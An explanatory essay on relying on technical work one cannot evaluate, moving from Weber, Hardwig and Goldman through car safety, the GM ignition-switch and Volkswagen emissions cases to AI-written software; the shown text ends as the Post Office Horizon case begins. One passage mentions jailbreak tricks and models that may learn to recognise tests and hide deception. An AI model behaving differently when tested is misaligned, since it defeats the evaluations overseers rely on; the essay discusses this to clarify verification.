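# Relying on technical work one cannot evaluate, from cars to AI-written software

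## What does it mean to depend on work one cannot evaluate?

Nearly everyone depends on technical work that they could neither do nor assess. Patients take tablets whose chemistry they have never studied, and companies run their payroll on software that nobody there has read. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on someone or something else for a belief or a result without having the grounds for it, and perhaps without being able to assess those grounds. Economists, statisticians and psychologists have each studied parts of it. AI systems that write software and do research are a new case.

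The sociologist Max Weber described this kind of dependence in *Science as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917. A streetcar passenger, unless he is a physicist, has no idea how the car gets into motion, and he does not need to know. He counts on the car's behaviour and plans his day around it. Weber thought science had given the people in his audience the belief that they could find out how such things worked whenever they wished, rather than more knowledge of the conditions they lived under. They believed this because they saw no mysterious forces at work, only things that somebody could in principle calculate.

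A person who asks an AI agent for a program and cannot read the result is in a similar position to that passenger. Ferris and Bonilla (2026) studied one such person in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, using two interviews and six months of project records. She had no formal training in software engineering, and she used AI agents to build and run a platform that handled scheduling, payroll and note-taking support for a healthcare practice. She could not have built it alone or realistically read all its code. One important difference is that thousands of people ride the same streetcar and the company that runs it employs engineers, while her platform served one practice and the agents that reviewed its code belonged to the same family of models as the agent that wrote it.

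The passenger and the operator are both clients, meaning people or organisations that commission or use a piece of work and rely on it. The provider is whoever or whatever does the work, such as an expert, a firm or a machine. "Rely" is a safer word here than "trust", which many philosophers reserve for something narrower. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones's view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only things that have wills, among which she counts firms and government bodies. If a shelf gives way, its owner may be disappointed but has no reason to feel betrayed. A client can ask whether an AI agent's program works without deciding whether the agent is more like the shelf or the firm.

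A language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can continue a text plausibly, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. In part of this further training, people rate or compare the model's outputs, and the training procedure shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, developers also use automatic checks of the answer. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop with other software. In Ferris and Bonilla's description, the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits the task or something stops it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent by this loop, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) emphasizes planning and acting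 with little or no human oversight. The use of human judgements in training matters for the client's problem because raters can reward only qualities they can perceive, so they may rate work that merely looks right as highly as work that is right.

### Four abilities

The phrase "cannot evaluate" covers several different inabilities. Suppose a car owner pays a garage to repair squealing brakes.

A licensed driver can use her car's repaired brakes without knowing anything about hydraulics, because she only has to press the pedal to slow the car.

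Judging the result of a repair is harder. It means being able to tell, for example, whether the pads are thicker than the manufacturer's minimum, whether the brakes grip evenly on both sides, and whether the car would still stop at the foot of a long descent when fully loaded. A gentle drive home from the garage tests almost none of this. An inspector with a gauge and a test rig can judge much of it without having met the mechanic.

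Judging how the repair was made is a separate skill. It means being able to tell whether the mechanic cleaned the sliding parts, tightened the bolts to the right torque, and got all the air out of the fluid lines. A test drive won't reveal every mistake, since a slightly loose bolt still holds at first.

The last of the four is making, which here means doing the repair oneself. The ability to do a repair is separate from the ability to judge it, so the four don't form a ladder with making at the top. A retired mechanic with bad hands can judge the result and the method but can no longer do the job. An amateur who follows a video may fit new brake pads and be unable to say whether they are safe.

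If the owner can only use the brakes, she will still notice some failures, such as the pedal sinking to the floor, the car pulling to the left, or the squeal coming back. This falls well short of judging the repair, because a sinking pedal proves that something is wrong but a firm one is only weak evidence that nothing is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one repair in ten is faulty and that an owner would notice three in ten of the faults within a week. After a week without trouble, the chance that her own repair is faulty has fallen from 10 per cent to about 7, which is still too high for her to trust the brakes on a mountain road.

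Judging a result also requires a standard. A specification states what the work is supposed to do, and verification is the checking of finished work for correctness, usually against a specification. The owner's specification was "stop the squeal", which a lazy mechanic could meet by putting a little grease behind worn pads. A client without technical knowledge may therefore be unable both to check the work and to write down what the check should cover. But she knows things the mechanic does not, such as that she tows a trailer through the mountains every weekend. Software requests can also lack a clear standard. Ferris and Bonilla give the example of a request for "a pretty website", which leaves the agent without a measurable outcome to aim at.

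A client can find some defects in software by checking only its results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python a series of small programming tasks, which an AI agent carried out for them, and planted defects in some of the agent's solutions. One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the planted defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily have exposed the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. A client could run that test without reading code, but would have to think of refunds, which a bookkeeper might do sooner than a programmer.

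Many clients check only whether a program appears to run. *Explaining vibe coding* (Rijo, 2026) defines vibe coding as describing a program in ordinary language and judging the result in this way. Someone who works like this can use the program but can judge its results only to a small extent.

### Opacity

A process is opaque when its user cannot follow or inspect the steps, and so cannot judge how the work was produced. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser takes this idea from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations and notes that the steps may be inaccessible in practice or in principle. He finds much older cases in the division of labour. During the French Revolution, teams of human calculators produced giant mathematical tables. Each calculator needed to understand only one step, though a leading mathematician could in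 principle survey the whole. Adam Smith's example has no such overseer. Smith wrote that the number of people who contribute to the ordinary comforts of a labourer in a rich country "exceeds all computation".

Opacity is relative to a person. A car's brakes are opaque to its owner but not to a mechanic, and an evening class would help the owner understand them. But Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to accounts that always attribute opacity to a person's lack of skill or to the limits of human minds. He argues that some computational methods are opaque for other reasons, which remedies aimed at those limitations do not address.

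If Alvarado is right, Weber's assurance that one could always find out holds for streetcars but not for everything. It fits an example in his own lecture badly. He bet that almost every economist in the hall would give a different answer if asked why money sometimes buys more and sometimes less, so a citizen who wanted to find out would have found no settled answer. An AI-written program is more like the streetcar, since a skilled person with enough time could read the code. Researchers still understand the inner workings of the model that wrote it poorly, which makes the model more like Weber's example of money.

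### Errors that announce themselves, late errors and untraced errors

How much a client loses by being unable to evaluate work depends on what happens when the work is bad. Some errors are obvious, as when a car will not start. In *Artifical Debt*, a programmer's blog post, Brent (2026) tells of a cousin who had used AI to build a web application for the local basketball club. A year later, two days before an important game, it stopped working. The cousin did not know how to fix it, and asking the AI to fix it did not help. Still, he knew that he had a problem, which piece of work had caused it, and whom to call.

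Other errors show up late. Brake pads wear down over thousands of kilometres, and a poor set feels like a good one for most of that distance. On the healthcare platform, the operator could try a page to see whether it worked, but she could not see whether a backup was usable. Ferris and Bonilla found that several of the monitors she had for this checked only that certain intermediate events had taken place, which did not establish that a working backup existed. A missing backup could therefore go unnoticed until someone needed it.

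An untraced error causes damage that nobody connects to its source. A biased statistic is the typical case. One report on the same platform calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, leaving out those that had not run. Suppose that of 100 checks, 88 pass, 2 fail and 10 never run. The report shows 88 out of 90, or 98 per cent, but the operator also needs to know that 10 checks have no result. If one of those 10 covered payroll, an employee may be underpaid for a year and blame the tax office. The faulty pass rate is on record only because someone found it. Collections of known failures will tend to undercount errors of this sort, because those that nobody finds are never written up.

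Which group an error falls into depends partly on who is looking and with what tools. Dissanayake and colleagues built their experiment around this. In two of the conditions the agent's code was wrong, but in one the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem, while in the other the checks passed. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks where it was silent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The tasks were short, the defects were artificial, and success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on the billing task, so the overall rate can't be assumed to hold for working software. The confidence ratings are more troubling, because they show that a client who misses a silent error often feels confident that the work is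 right.

Errors that appear late or are never traced to their source deserve most of the attention, though an obvious error, such as a brake pedal failing on a hill, can also do terrible harm. When a fault is obvious, the client's ignorance hardly matters. She takes the car back, refuses to pay and warns her neighbours, which gives the garage a reason to do better. All of this works less well when the fault appears late. By the time the brake pads wear through, the garage may have changed hands, and it is hard to tell whether poor workmanship or hard driving was the cause. A fault that is never traced leads to no complaint, so a careless provider keeps the same good reputation as a careful one and may sincerely believe it has earned it.

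In these cases, ordinary experience does not replace the client's own evaluation. She cannot evaluate the work herself, but the philosopher John Hardwig has argued that relying on others can still be rational. She then needs a substitute, such as a licence, a test, a record of past jobs, a second expert or perhaps another machine. What can replace her evaluation, and where does the substitute fail? The garage's twelve-month guarantee is one such substitute, but it covers only the faults that somebody notices within that time.

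## When is it rational to trust an expert or a machine one cannot check?

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things Hardwig believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor, which mixes fuel with air, needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to gather it for all of them. If a belief is rational only when the believer has the evidence for it, then most of what an educated person believes is not rational. Hardwig rejected that conclusion and tried to show where the reasoning goes wrong.

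### Good reasons about someone else's good reasons

Suppose A is a mechanic, B owns the car, and p is the claim that its carburettor needs rebuilding. A has evidence for p, meaning anything that counts towards establishing its truth, such as the state of the part when she took it apart. B has no such evidence, but he knows that A has repaired engines for years and spent the morning on his. This gives him good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. According to Hardwig, B then has good reasons to believe p as well.

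B's reasons are all about A. They support the claim that she carried out the inquiry that p calls for, and B can often establish that much without being able to follow the inquiry. Hardwig tests the idea on a layperson who has very little else to go on. This person

1. has not carried out the inquiry,
2. is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps never could be,
3. cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence, and
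4. may not even understand the evidence or how it supports the conclusion.

Hardwig thought he was in this position with relativity. After losing a struggle with first-year calculus, he suspected that no amount of effort would let him understand the evidence. He still held that such a person's belief can be rational. He argued, among other things, that people in a complex society can never learn everything known that bears on their beliefs. If only first-hand evidence made beliefs rational, individuals would become less rational as knowledge grew, which seems absurd.

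Hardwig accepts that a car owner could learn enough to judge engines for himself, or any other subject within his talents, but not every subject. Someone who insisted on independent judgement everywhere would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs, because he could give each subject far less study than an expert does. Asking a second mechanic whether the first is any good may be a sensible precaution, but it doesn't restore the owner's independence, because he then depends on two experts.

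Hardwig argues that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert judge whether they are good. The layperson can, however, refuse to defer on the ground that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument directly.

### Are B's reasons evidence?

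Hardwig also made a claim that is harder to accept. He argued that B's reasons for trusting A, however good, are not evidence for p, so the case for a faulty carburettor is no stronger after B learns of A's findings than before. A chain of people citing one another must end with someone who has examined the thing itself.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for believing p, then B's reasons are themselves evidence for p, at least for B. Hardwig had already answered this objection in a footnote. If a third person, C, has evidence against p, he wrote, only A's findings count against that evidence, and B's confidence in A adds nothing to them.

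Much of this dispute depends on what "evidence" means. If it means whatever should make a person more confident of a claim, Almassi is right, because a car owner who hears a competent mechanic's diagnosis should be more confident than before that the carburettor is at fault. Hardwig's footnote is also right that a person who has already counted A's findings should not count B's belief as a further finding. Hardwig said that most of his argument would still hold if his critics granted only that B's reasons depend on A's. This dependence is what matters in practice for a client, because a mechanic's certificates give no support to her diagnosis if she never opened the bonnet.

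### Choosing between two experts

Hardwig granted that when experts disagree and a layperson has no way to rank them, she must suspend belief or choose on a basis that is not rational. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is less pessimistic. He asks how a novice can justifiably believe one of two rival experts more than the other while remaining a novice. Suppose one garage tells the owner of the squealing brakes that she needs new pads, and another tells her that the hydraulic system is failing. She has no opinion of her own about hydraulics to help her decide between them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use instead.

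She could start with the mechanics' arguments. Most of their statements will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell whether they are true, but she may still notice how well each mechanic responds to the other. If one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because she is drawing a conclusion about the mechanics and not about the brakes. The evidence is weak, because a quick and fluent answer may come from practice at sounding sure rather than from long familiarity with the problem. Goldman notes that there is a market in law courts for an expert's manner.

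Agreement among experts looks more solid, and the obvious thing to do is to ask more garages and count. Goldman's warning is about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. He proves the point with probability theory. Let H be the claim that the hydraulics are failing, and let X and Y be two mechanics who both assert it. The strength of their joint testimony is the product of two ratios:

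P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)

× P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that X asserts H in 80 per cent of the cases where it is true and in 20 per cent of those where it is false. The first ratio is then 4, so an owner who started at even odds should now be 80 per cent confident in H. If Y only reads X's report and signs it nine times out of ten, whatever the state of the car, the second ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, and the owner should stay at 80 per cent. If Y instead examines the car himself without seeing X's report, and is as accurate as she is, the second ratio is also 4. Multiplying the two ratios gives 16, so the owner's confidence should rise to about 94 per cent.

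Y can usefully check X's work by reading her report, thinking of objections she missed and testing them, as long as he would sometimes have caught her mistake. When several providers or checkers tend to make errors on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This may be a problem for the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, because its code writer and code reviewers came from the same family of models.

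Goldman concluded that a small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. A novice often can't tell whether they are, and then a modest majority gives the novice little reason to side with it. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we could assume experts are independent until something suggests otherwise. Goldman did not accept this, because people in the same field so often take their opinions from the same third parties.

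The owner can also look for other experts' appraisals of the two mechanics, including licences and diplomas. Goldman regards these as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A licence therefore shows that a mechanic met the standards of the trade, which the owner could not have found out by talking to him, but it doesn't show whether those standards are good. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose critique cast serious doubt on the expertise of the mental health professions despite their many credentials.

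Interests and biases are often the easiest of the five for an outsider to discover. The owner may not understand hydraulics, but she can see that the second garage would earn more from its diagnosis. Goldman reports a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone distorted a result, but it gives a reader who can't follow the studies a reason to ask who paid for them. This kind of evidence helps least when a whole field shares a bias. Researchers who compete for funds may all overstate their findings to outsiders, which leaves the novice no unbiased rival to prefer.

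Goldman thinks the fifth source, the experts' track records, may be the best. But using it seems to require knowledge the novice lacks. To know how often a mechanic has been right about hydraulics, the owner would apparently need to know the right answers about hydraulics.

### How a technical claim becomes checkable

Goldman's solution is that an outsider who cannot check a claim now may be able to check it later. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can say today whether this is true, but anyone standing in the street in Santa Fe will know on the day. The same statement will then have changed from esoteric to what Goldman calls exoteric, meaning that people outside the field can judge it.

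Repairs work similarly. Few drivers could predict which repair would start a dead engine, but any driver can hear the engine start afterwards. If someone repeatedly predicts correctly what will work, outsiders can infer that she has knowledge or a method they lack. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks an effective medicine has chosen from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a workable series of steps among indefinitely many. How much a particular run of successes proves is a statistical question.

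An outsider who has verified one expert can also use her to find others. If she trained someone or vouches for a colleague, the outsider has some reason to believe that person shares her knowledge, though good practitioners can be poor teachers. Credentials become more useful too, because the outsider now has a reason to trust the people who award them.

The method works only for claims that can eventually be seen to be true or false, and it may test only part of a job. When the squeal stops, the owner learns that the mechanic can stop squeals, but not whether the brakes will hold on a long descent with a loaded trailer. A mechanic who silenced worn pads with grease would have a good record for a while. The owner also needs access to the record. Goldman points out that a juror listening to two expert witnesses cannot leave the court to look up how often each has been right.

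### Cognitive islands

For some subjects, there may never be a point when everyone can see the answer. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if it produces results whose success the average adult can recognise, and subtle if it doesn't. Obviousness comes in degrees, and checking an accountant, for example, may take some algebra. A subtle field may still have links to an obvious one. Nguyen cannot judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. A cognitive island is a subtle field isolated from obvious ones, so only people who already have some expertise in it can recognise an expert. He thinks the likeliest examples are morality and the appreciation of art.

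Experts can still be useful on islands. Most people who want moral advice have some moral sense, and they can notice when a friend keeps pointing out considerations that they had missed and, on reflection, accept. Nguyen worries about people whose sense of the subject is badly wrong to begin with. They will choose advisers who share their errors, take the advisers' agreement as confirmation and become more confident. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to people who are diligent and sincere. Islands also make it very hard to agree on a public licence, because people with different views may recognise different experts and then cannot settle a dispute by appointing some.

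Nguyen counts car repair as part of the mainland, the domains where non-experts can test expertise. If a car that wouldn't start this morning starts now, anyone can see evidence of the mechanic's skill without knowing about engines. The quality of a brake repair is less obvious, but it affects things that anyone can see, such as the reading on an inspector's test rig and, eventually, whether the car crashes.

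Outsiders can check most software work too, though some of it is hard to check. Anyone can see that a page loads, and a bookkeeper could catch the refund defect without reading code. Ordinary use doesn't reveal other properties, such as whether a stranger could read the patients' files. A hired tester can try to break in and show the client a file that should have been private. But a failed attempt shows much less than a successful one, and the client needs some way to judge how good the tester was. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamps" for fields where the tests and links exist but are hard for outsiders to use, at least for a time. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash.

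AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is harder for outsiders to judge than software, and they may have no independent way to judge a few parts of it. Some results are easy to check. If a researcher says that a certain trick will make a chatbot give instructions it is supposed to refuse, anyone can watch the trick work. Much of the rest is linked to statistics, computer security and machine learning, whose methods have proved useful elsewhere. The hardest questions have weaker links to those fields. Suppose a training method stops a model from deceiving its users in every test. Researchers may disagree about whether the method removed the tendency or taught the model to recognise tests, and an outsider cannot tell from the results, which are the same in both cases. A later failure might settle the question, but by then the outsider would have relied on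 the wrong answer. In the meantime, someone who funds such research has to choose advisers partly by whether their reasoning seems sound, and Nguyen expects errors to compound in this situation.

### Trust as not asking

People who rely on something every day do not keep reviewing their reasons for doing so. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that this unquestioning reliance is an important form of trust. On his account, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. The person is disposed to accept straight away that the thing will work, and to set aside doubts about it unless they are unusually strong.

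Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A beginner halfway up a wall already relies on the rope, and may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use, but she still worries that hers will. In one training method, she jumps off repeatedly from a little above her last anchor until falling bores her. She trusts the rope, in Nguyen's sense, only once she stops thinking about it and can give the climb her full attention. This differs from Karen Jones's view of trust, though Nguyen doesn't claim that a rope has intentions. He thinks people build some objects so closely into their activity that they feel something like betrayal when one fails, much as they do when their memory fails.

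Nobody has enough attention to question everything, so some trust of this kind is unavoidable, but it removes a check on errors. Nguyen gives the example of the shopping list that he and his wife keep in a shared online document. He buys whatever is on it, including any errors introduced by him, his wife or the software. He describes building new technology into one's life too readily as a modern form of gullibility. The problem is worse with software that its makers keep changing, because the version a user learned to trust may not be the one she is using now.

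An unquestioning attitude can therefore be reasonable if the person had good reasons for adopting it and knows what should make them reconsider. A climber, for example, might reconsider trusting a rope after a hard fall or after seeing a cut in it. The operator of the healthcare platform would also need a list of reasons to reconsider, which might include a new version of the model, a new kind of task or a change to the payroll rules. Without that list, her trust could continue for years after the reasons for it no longer held.

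### From experts to machines

The expert in Hardwig's account, A, is a person who has reasons for a belief. A computer program may have nothing that counts as a reason, and its users may be unable to follow how it reached a result. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for whether its result deserves belief. Many advanced systems have too many of these elements for any human to check.

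One response is to make the program more transparent. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) describes a system, BenevolentAI, that searched the biomedical literature and picked out an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for COVID-19. A diagram of the system's data shows the drug acting on proteins that help the virus enter cells, and a pharmacologist can judge whether this makes sense. This transparency gives the expert user something like A's reasons, but it gives much less to a patient, who can't judge the diagram.

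Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an alternative in 2018 under the name of computational reliabilism. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, trace it to a theory of justification that Goldman had developed in the 1970s. If a person believes p because of the result of a reliable computational process, then the belief is justified, where a reliable process is one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The person need not know how the process works. She does need grounds for thinking it reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four places to look for them:

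- verification and validation, which means checking that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results fit the world;
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- the history of successes and failures with programs of this kind;
- the knowledge of experts who build and use them.

The last two closely resemble Goldman's track records and expert appraisals. Robustness analysis resembles his agreement among experts and has the same problem, because several models that share a mistaken assumption will produce the same mistaken result.

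Durán argues that, under the theory, a high score alone does not make a program worthy of belief. His example is a notorious program that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on the same photographs with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original program had picked up a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still judges it unreliable. He argues that predictive accuracy does not establish scientific merit, and that designers can often raise it by selecting the data and adjusting the program's settings. The labels are a further reason for doubt, because they recorded whom the police wanted and whom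 the courts had convicted, so the score measures how well the program predicts those records rather than who committed crimes. Durán therefore wants other indicators of reliability too, including sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other researchers.

Schmidt and Blatt find a different gap in the theory, which ascribes reliability to the computer even though a person forms the belief, and two people can form different beliefs from the same screen. They discuss a robot that helps police search places where there may be radioactive material. If its display reads "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may conclude that there is certainly a door, while somebody who knows the system will be more careful. The robot's map shows only radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this could look at an accurate map of a contaminated laboratory and believe that the room is safe, so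 the officer and the robot have to be reliable together.

Schmidt and Blatt add that the required standard depends on what is at stake. A rate of correct results that is good enough for sorting holiday photographs would not be good enough for finding a dirty bomb. Since most users cannot assess the four kinds of grounds themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to certify such systems. The certifier would need to know the main design choices and the problems the developers expected, so some transparency remains necessary, though only for the certifier. The user, like Hardwig's B, then has good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons.

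### When nobody understands the whole

Hardwig said that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. On the usual account, scientists cope with what they can't check by trusting colleagues who can. Hardwig gives the example of a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Many of them would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in it, but they could rely on colleagues who had done that part of the work and could answer for it. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen objects that with opaque AI there may be no such person. A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, not from rules that a programmer wrote. If nobody understands what the network picked up in training, Koskinen argues, then there is nobody whom others could trust to understand it.

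The reply in *Of Opaque Oracles* uses the case of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists have good reason to rely on it, as they do, even though nobody can follow how it gets from sequence to shape. Durán notes that it can reach atomic accuracy even where no similar structure is known. According to the reply, such reliance requires that trustworthy people have established by experiment how reliable the network is for the purpose in question, but not that anyone understands it. AlphaFold2 had a particularly good test in a recurring contest called CASP. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and then compare the predictions with the measurements. Competitors therefore can't learn the answers in advance or choose easy proteins.

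On this view, Hardwig's chain still ends with a person who has evidence, but the evidence is about how well the network performs, not why this protein folds as it does. That seems enough to answer Koskinen when three conditions hold: there is an independent way to find the right answers, the tested cases resemble those the system will be used for, and the testers are honest and competent. Protein structure meets the first condition because laboratories had spent decades measuring shapes by other means.

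An accountant can partly check an AI-written payroll program by working out what a sample of employees should have received. AI safety research often can't be checked against known answers in this way. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether a detection method finds it, but they can't yet measure how a more capable model that nobody has built will behave when people depend on it.

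## Why can people safely drive cars they do not understand?

Most drivers know very little about their cars, and hardly any could say how the engine times its sparks. They are still right to drive every day, because other people do the work that lets them drive safely without this knowledge. People who rely on tools they don't understand often use the example of cars to argue that nobody needs to understand an AI tool either, but they leave out that work. Their argument applies to another tool only if somebody does the same work for that tool.

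Cars are safe only in a limited sense, since about 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. But vehicle faults seldom seem to be the cause. In a US government survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, investigators attributed the last critical failure before the crash to the driver in 94 per cent of cases and to the vehicle in about 2 per cent. The true share for vehicles may be higher, because investigators can miss defects that leave no mark.

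### What stands behind a car

Several things protect a driver who knows nothing about engineering:

- **Many identical copies.** Suppose a defect causes a crash in one car in 100,000 each year. An owner who keeps her car for ten years has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a crash. A million cars of the same model will have about ten a year, which is enough for somebody to see a pattern.
- **A stable design.** Past crashes are good evidence about future ones only if the cars stay the same.
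- **Failures that drivers notice.** A driver who can't explain a stalling engine can still report it.
- **Crash records.** The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has kept data on every fatal crash since 1975, and it also takes complaints from drivers.
- **Type approval.** European authorities approve a model, on the basis of tests, before anyone may sell it. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and NHTSA buys some of the cars and tests them afterwards.
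- **Periodic inspection.** In Britain an inspector examines most cars every year once they are three years old. This can catch wear and some careless or dishonest repairs, which happen long after type approval.
- **Recalls.** A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must offer a remedy to every affected owner, including those who have noticed nothing.
- **Product liability.** People whom a defective car injures can sue its maker, in many places without having to prove carelessness.
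- **Engineers who understand each part.** Perhaps nobody knows the whole car in detail, but somebody knows the ignition switch and can find out why it failed.

The driver needs to know little of this. *Appraising Black-Boxed Technology* (2018) names four reasons for trusting a device whose inner workings one cannot inspect: one's own understanding, the word of experts, experience of using it, and vetting by other people. Most drivers have plenty of experience and rely on others for nearly everything else.

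The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in *Epistemically engineered environments* (2020), argues that social practices entitle users to expect certain things of the people who design and make an instrument. A driver relies on such a practice when she believes her fuel gauge. If the gauge is wrong because its maker neglected something she was entitled to expect, then on Goldberg's account her belief was not justified, even though she was not careless. Her justification therefore depends on how well the manufacturer did its job. Goldberg adds that users are entitled to hear about changes that affect how they use the instrument.

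### Ten years from complaint to recall

The protections can work slowly, as they did with an ignition switch that General Motors (GM) fitted to its small cars. GM approved the design in February 2002, although the supplier had reported that the switch didn't meet GM's specifications, according to the Washington Examiner's *Key events in GM's ignition switch recall* (2014). The key turned too easily, and when the Chevrolet Cobalt went on sale in 2004, customers complained that they could shut off the engine by bumping the key with a knee, a congressman said at the House Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee's hearing *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014).

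GM's engineers knew about the stalling but did not treat it as a safety problem. They reasoned that a driver could still wrestle a stalled car to the side of the road, but they missed that turning the key also disabled the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated the stalling for GM, found that because it was not classed as a safety problem, repairing it had a lower priority and the cost could count against doing so, as MPR News reported in *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

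In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger ignition switch, but the new part kept the old part number. Jalopnik's *Your Guide To The Problem GM Didn't Fix Until People Died* (2014) explains that dealers and repair shops therefore had no obvious way to tell the two apart. By the end of 2007 GM knew of at least four crashes in which the key had been out of position. CNNMoney's *GM* timeline (2014) reports that GM opened an investigation in 2011, and that in 2012 its engineers noticed that these crashes involved only cars from the 2007 model year and earlier. They couldn't explain this because, as far as they knew, the switch had never changed.

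The explanation came from a lawsuit over the death of a young woman in a Cobalt in Georgia. An engineer working for her family compared an old switch with a new one and found that the parts inside differed. The family's lawyers presented the evidence to GM in April 2013, and GM's engineers confirmed the change that November, according to ClickOnDetroit's *10 key events in GM ignition switch recall* (2014).

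On 7 February 2014, GM notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration of an ignition switch defect in 619,122 cars (WWNO, 2014). The recall grew to 1.6 million cars by the end of the month (Center for Auto Safety, *General Motors Ignition Switch*) and later to 2.6 million. GM told owners to take everything else off their key rings until dealers could replace the switch, and it expected to finish the repairs by October. The government fined GM $35 million. GM had linked 13 deaths to the defect, but the compensation fund it set up eventually accepted 124 death claims and paid almost $600 million.

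The defect went unfixed for a decade, and some drivers took the blame in the meantime. A woman in Texas pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide after her boyfriend died in a 2004 crash in her Saturn Ion, which had the same switch. A judge cleared her in 2014. Complaints and crash reports had reached GM years before the recall, but they had little effect while GM alone decided what they meant. The defect was finally addressed because an outsider could get hold of the switch, open it and show a court what was inside. The repair then went to millions of people who had never had any trouble.

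### Passing the test and failing on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted too much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs. No driver could have felt this defect, because a car that emits too much may drive as well as a clean one. The cars also passed the laboratory test that regulators relied on, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust.

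In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation paid a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. The council expected the American versions to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The team fitted portable instruments to three cars. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit, so the instruments or routes were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high readings. Both Volkswagens had met the limit when tested on rollers in a California regulator's laboratory.

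The team published its results in 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Regulators asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and the company recalled the cars for a software update. The California regulator tested updated cars and found that their emissions on the road were still too high. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software made the cars behave differently during tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

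Type approval had established how the cars behaved during a test that the manufacturer knew in advance. The researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust under conditions that Volkswagen had not prepared for, so they did not need to read the software. The European Union has since added a road test, which applied to newly approved models from 2017. These models were at first allowed to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

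### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them liable for missing money. Some soon found that Horizon showed more cash than they had in the till.

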